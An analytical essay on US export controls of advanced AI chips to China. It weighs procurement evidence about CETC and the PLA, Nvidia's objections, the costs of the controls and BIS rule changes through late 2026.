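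The commission accused China's Communist Party of a campaign to acquire American technology by legal and illegal means, and put the cost of theft at $300 billion to $600 billion a year. That very wide range comes from a US counterintelligence official quoted in a newspaper, so it is best read as a rough guess. But the commission also thought AI was a poor fit for sweeping export controls, because many of the components that matter most to national security are also common in commercial products, and the American and Chinese technology industries are closely connected. Controls had to be strict enough to avoid giving away sensitive technology, but not so strict that they hurt American companies and slowed their research.

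It also doubted that the government could manage broad controls competently. The Commerce, Treasury and State departments all lacked technical staff. Congress had told Commerce in 2018 to identify emerging and foundational technologies that needed protection, but more than two years later Commerce had not named any under that provision.

The commission therefore looked for narrow controls that would have a large effect. It mainly chose lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and especially the most advanced ones. Very few companies make them, mostly in the Netherlands and Japan, so the US, Dutch and Japanese governments could together deny China something it couldn't easily replace. The commission wanted all three to move towards a presumption of denial for sales of these machines to China.

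"Targeted" here refers to the product, so the policy would apply to Chinese chip factories in general, including those with no known link to CETC or the PLA. The commission justified it by arguing that export controls should slow rivals' efforts to build their own industries in technologies with defence uses, as well as keep sensitive equipment out of their hands. That argument does not require proof that a particular factory supplies the military. One drawback is that CETC makes chipmaking machines itself, so a ban on foreign ones could send it new customers, although its machines cannot replace the most advanced lithography equipment.

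The commission also rejected cutting most research ties. It pointed out that 85 to 90 per cent of the top Chinese doctoral students at American universities stayed in the United States after graduating, so the country gained a good deal from the exchange. It preferred closer checks on visa applicants with links to foreign military and intelligence research institutes, a category that would include much of CETC.

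For finished AI chips, it recommended reporting requirements and controls on particular uses, to keep high-end American chips from being used in human rights abuses. Hikvision would have been an obvious target for these controls, since BIS had already listed it over surveillance in Xinjiang. A Chinese company with no part in such abuses could have kept buying the chips. In October 2022 BIS went well beyond this and required licences for sales of the most advanced AI chips to any buyer in China.

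## What do Chinese military purchasing records show, and do they justify chip controls?

The PLA publishes some of its contract awards, and these notices are the best public evidence of how much of its AI comes from CETC. McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown's CSET collected 2,857 AI-related notices from 2023 and 2024. They counted 1,560 winning organisations and studied the 338 that had won at least two contracts. CETC won 90 contracts, the most of any state-owned firm.

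The sample leaves out classified purchases, which probably include much of CETC's most sensitive work, and is missing a batch of notices from the first four months of 2023. The 2,090 notices that give a price total $535.5 million, while China's military budget is several hundred billion dollars a year. McFaul and colleagues defined AI broadly enough to include virtual-reality platforms and logistics systems, so some of these contracts may not require advanced chips.

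### CETC's share of the contracts

CETC's 90 contracts are about 3 per cent of the notices. The group won 58 per cent of its 155 recorded bids, slightly below the 63 per cent for state-owned firms in general. Both rates are probably too high, because each notice names only the three most competitive bidders.

Nontraditional vendors, CSET's term for suppliers that don't report state ownership, won 764 contracts, or 27 per cent of the notices, but their contracts were much smaller. The table gives McFaul and colleagues' figures for the 338 suppliers, except for the number of contracts won by state-owned firms, which is estimated from those firms' total and average contract values.

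| Type of supplier | Suppliers | Contracts | Recorded value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned firms | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

State-owned firms therefore received about 63 per cent of the recorded money, and more than half of that went to research institutes inside the defence groups. CETC won more than a fifth of the state-owned firms' contracts, according to the estimate in the table.

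CETC's total combines the awards of many subsidiaries, and individual institutes won far fewer contracts. The 54th institute won seven, including a simulator for controlling medium-range drones and a software module for processing and combining data. The 28th, the command-systems laboratory in Nanjing, won five, including one worth $5.1 million for a system to gather and apply large amounts of data and one worth $1.5 million for supporting modules for a big-data application.

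The Nanjing institute advertises products that combine information and help commanders make decisions, so these contracts look like its ordinary business. They are also a better guide to what it does than BIS's description of it as a major AI chip entity.

### Old suppliers and new ones

Eleven of the fifteen organisations with the most contracts were state-owned firms or research institutions with defence ties, so restricting groups such as CETC reaches the PLA's leading AI suppliers. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers were nontraditional vendors. The vast majority of these vendors and most of the research institutions are under no US sanctions, so checking Chinese customers against the Entity List would miss most of the organisations in the sample.

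The most successful nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for a speech-processing and translation system. BIS added iFlytek, a large speech-recognition company, to its Entity List in 2019. Two years later, iFlytek reportedly gave up its shares in iFlytek Digital, but iFlytek executives were behind the new owners. Listing a company may not restrict a business it later sells in this way.

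Some of these nontraditional vendors have ties to the state. Sichuan Tengden, which sold a combat drone to the PLA's Rocket Force, is one of the first companies outside the state sector known to have supplied a complete weapons system. Its founder had been a deputy director of a state aircraft design institute, and two regional governments invested in it. McFaul and colleagues think many nontraditional vendors have indirect or hidden state ties. They also don't know whether military-civil fusion helped these firms win contracts, since China's technology sector was growing quickly anyway.

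### American chips in the records

Some Chinese military purchasing records name the AI chips being bought, though contracts for AI software don't usually reveal which chips the software runs on. *Silicon Twist*, a 2022 CSET study of 66,000 purchase records from 2020, found 24 contracts by Chinese military buyers for 97 AI chips, nearly all American-designed. None of the seven vendors was on a US list, and probably none of the chips needed a licence under the rules of the time. The buyers were PLA units and state-owned defence enterprises. CETC is an enterprise of this kind, but CSET's summary doesn't name it.

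By April 2026, the United States had required licences to export advanced chips anywhere in China for more than three years, but PLA units were still requesting them. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. In 2024, another unit sought supercomputer time and required the supplier to offer Nvidia chips.

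WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, searched more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Its *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that 177 records mention Nvidia's A100 and 58 mention the H100. The National University of Defense Technology awarded the largest contract, worth about $55 million, for a computing cluster. That is a tenth of the total value of the priced notices in CSET's sample.

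The title of WireScreen's announcement overstates this evidence. Neither a tender, which shows that a unit wanted a chip, nor an award, which shows that a supplier promised one, proves delivery. WireScreen itself found failed tenders and shortages. It also has a commercial interest in persuading companies that they need to screen Chinese customers, but that is no reason to dismiss the records, especially since CSET found similar requests.

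Neither McFaul and Bresnick's analysis nor WireScreen's announcement names CETC as a buyer. This is only weak evidence that CETC doesn't use American chips, since a company can buy hardware for its own laboratories without a PLA unit publishing a request. Still, these records don't prove that CETC gets Nvidia chips.

The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* found that at least 23 Chinese companies on Nvidia's list of partners had won bids to supply universities, companies and laboratories with military ties. The records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products. The article also shows that China Electronics Corporation has large stakes in two of Nvidia's partners, but this is a different state-owned group from CETC, and their similar names make them easy to confuse.

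### From CETC to the whole of China

An argument that starts with CETC and ends with a country-wide chip control needs roughly these steps:

1. CETC supplies AI to the PLA.
2. Civilian technology reaches suppliers like CETC.
3. Restrictions on named buyers therefore leak.
4. The United States must therefore restrict sales to every buyer in China.

The award notices show that CETC supplies AI to the PLA, and CETC's products also fit what the PLA wants. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of PLA requests to learn the military's priorities for AI in command, surveillance and targeting, and CETC already sells command systems for the army, navy and air force.

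There is less evidence that civilian technology reaches CETC. In most of CSET's examples, civilian companies sell directly to the PLA, and a start-up that wins a drone contract may be CETC's competitor rather than its supplier. One exception is PIESAT, a listed satellite-data company that has partnered with CETC and wins military contracts of its own. But McFaul and colleagues don't say what technology, if any, passed between them.

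AI models are a more convincing route for civilian technology to reach the military. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that defence companies have won contracts to develop AI tools for the Chinese armed forces. McFaul and Bresnick found PLA requests that specify models from DeepSeek, a commercial AI company, for tasks such as translation, image comparison and control of groups of unmanned vehicles. A defence company that wins such a contract has to build on a civilian model. Because DeepSeek makes its models openly available, the contractor can download one without DeepSeek's knowledge, and no one has to compel DeepSeek to help.

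Restrictions on named buyers don't stop every sale, since an unlisted supplier can buy a chip and resell it. The rules themselves also allow some sales. According to The Wire China, Chinese companies can legally sell some foreign-made Nvidia products to universities on the Entity List if the products fall below certain technical thresholds and don't contain too many controlled parts. BIS could block some of these sales to CETC by putting more of its institutes under the foreign direct product rule, as it did with the 28th. That wouldn't affect ordinary Chinese buyers, but it also wouldn't stop a supplier from hiding the final customer's identity.

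Country-wide controls aren't necessarily the answer, because they are evaded too. The United States barred the A100 and H100 from general sale in China in October 2022, yet both continued to appear in military purchasing records. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, the WireScreen report behind the announcement, concludes that the controls caused shortages but didn't end the military's access. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen (2026), in CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, also say that large-scale smuggling undermines the controls, and they assess whether technology that verifies a chip's location could help regulators.

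Still, a country-wide control has a practical advantage, because if few advanced chips enter China legally, a military buyer has fewer to divert and officials have more reason to question any that turn up. In 2022, CSET proposed a similar approach, with controls based on a chip's technical features, because officials had so much trouble identifying military customers. But none of these studies makes the comparison that matters, which is how many more chips the PLA would get under a strict system of vetted buyers than under a country-wide control.

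McFaul and Bresnick have a better argument for country-wide controls that doesn't depend on CETC. China's commercial laboratories train its best models, many of them on American-designed chips, and the PLA then uses those models. Restricting military buyers can't prevent this because the laboratories that need the chips are civilian. Slowing their work on new models would also delay the PLA's access to those models.

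This argument is weak because nobody has measured the military benefit. The laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s wanted them for work with DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B, models that already existed and that Washington can't recall. Tighter controls would affect later models, but it is unclear how much worse a PLA translation or planning tool would be with last year's model. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that officials are making these decisions with incomplete information. They think the risk of doing too little is much greater than the cost to industry, a reasonable judgement that purchasing records can't establish.

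### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNN (2025) that there was no need to worry about the PLA building on American technology. "They simply can't rely on it," he said, because Washington could limit the supply at any time. He added that China already had plenty of computing capacity for its military.

McFaul and Bresnick reply that PLA units keep asking for the chips. They can't tell how many the PLA uses, and many of the notices they read require domestic technology, as Huang would expect. But the requests are evidence against the idea that Chinese officers regard American chips as useless.

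Huang's point about reliability is strongest for equipment that needs a steady supply of parts. A navy, for example, wouldn't want a missile system that needed new parts from California each year. The point is much weaker for training an AI model, because the model still works after the supply of chips ends.

Nvidia has also pointed to the number of chips involved. One spokesperson told The Wire China that China has "millions of domestic chips, more than enough for every military use". Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post-Washington export controls* reports that another, John Rizzo, said advanced AI systems usually need at least 100,000 chips, far more than appear in WireScreen's records. The largest training projects may need that many, but a laboratory can run an existing model with only a few.

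If Nvidia is right about China's domestic supply, it has a good reply to people who worry about chips in CETC's laboratories. The reply is weaker against McFaul and Bresnick's argument about DeepSeek, because commercial laboratories need the best chips in very large numbers.

### Costs to companies and research

China accounted for 13 per cent of Nvidia's sales in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, according to Semafor's *Nvidia CEO downplays China risks ahead of Beijing trip* (2025). CNAS (2026) reports that renting an H100 costs more than it did several years ago and that AI companies blame limited chip manufacturing capacity for slowing their expansion. While that shortage lasts, Nvidia can probably replace much of its Chinese business by selling the chips elsewhere.

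The long-term drawbacks of chip controls are harder to judge. Huang told CNN that China's restrictions on rare earths had pushed American companies to develop their own supply, and that American chip controls would have the same effect in China. CSET warned in 2022 that a complete embargo on chip exports to China would alienate US partners in the region and endanger the American chip industry. The controls since then have been narrower and cover only advanced chips, but they still give Chinese companies a reason to replace Nvidia.

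Researchers face a different harm, the loss of academic partnerships. In September 2024 a House committee reported that US research money had gone to people and institutions with ties to China's defence sector. The University of Michigan then ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and the University of California, Berkeley, ended one with Tsinghua. The committee had reason for concern, as Shanghai Jiao Tong won 15 of the PLA contracts in CSET's sample and Tsinghua won seven. But a large university can have one group working on drone targeting and hundreds working on other subjects, such as medicine. Ending a partnership can affect all of them, and a country-wide chip control also restricts medical researchers along with the drone group. McFaul and colleagues want US policy to leave room for harmless and useful collaboration.

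### US chip policy since 2022

The country-wide licence requirement that BIS introduced in October 2022 has remained in place through several policy changes. BIS kept it a year later while closing loopholes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

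On 8 December 2025 President Trump said the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. The rule kept the licence requirement but replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar or weaker chips. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists conditions that include testing in the United States, customer checks and proof of sufficient American supply.

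These conditions depend on exporters being able to tell acceptable Chinese customers from military ones, which people who argue from the example of CETC say they can't do. The conditions also restrict what recipients can do with models trained on the chips. According to a summary by the law firm Fenwick, recipients may not transfer the weights to users they haven't disclosed to BIS. Taken literally, this would stop a company from releasing such a model openly, since it couldn't name everyone who might download it.

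The opening has had little effect so far. BIS Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that a small number of H200 sales had gone through, while Beijing was blocking its companies from importing the chips, according to The Wire China.

Some members of Congress want stricter rules. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up a package of bills on AI chips, chipmaking equipment and other AI technology. McFaul and Bresnick described the package as a small part of dozens of related proposals that Congress had not passed. Tom's Hardware reported that some Republicans also wanted a law giving Congress power over AI chip exports.

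The administration itself tightened the rules on 19 November, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The rule requires licences for data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, and BIS will review applications case by case. It also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a risk of diversion, though it exempts American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements.

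BIS justifies the remote-access control by saying that large amounts of computing power can train and run models that support military and intelligence work, such as weapons development and cyber-espionage. This reasoning is closer to McFaul and Bresnick's argument about commercial models than to an argument about CETC. But BIS exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies because it thinks they pose less of a threat, so it evidently believes it can separate at least some civilian uses from dangerous ones.

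Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" computing power as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is roughly 750 H100s, so the rule is aimed at large AI projects. Smaller purchases, such as a laboratory's order for sixteen chips, are left to the separate controls on military users.

In an unusual announcement, BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The Commerce Department had resisted new restrictions for some time, according to a CNN account relayed in ChinaTechNews.com's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the rule the first good-faith attempt to close loopholes in a year and a half, but Commerce will be responsible for enforcing it.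 Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.
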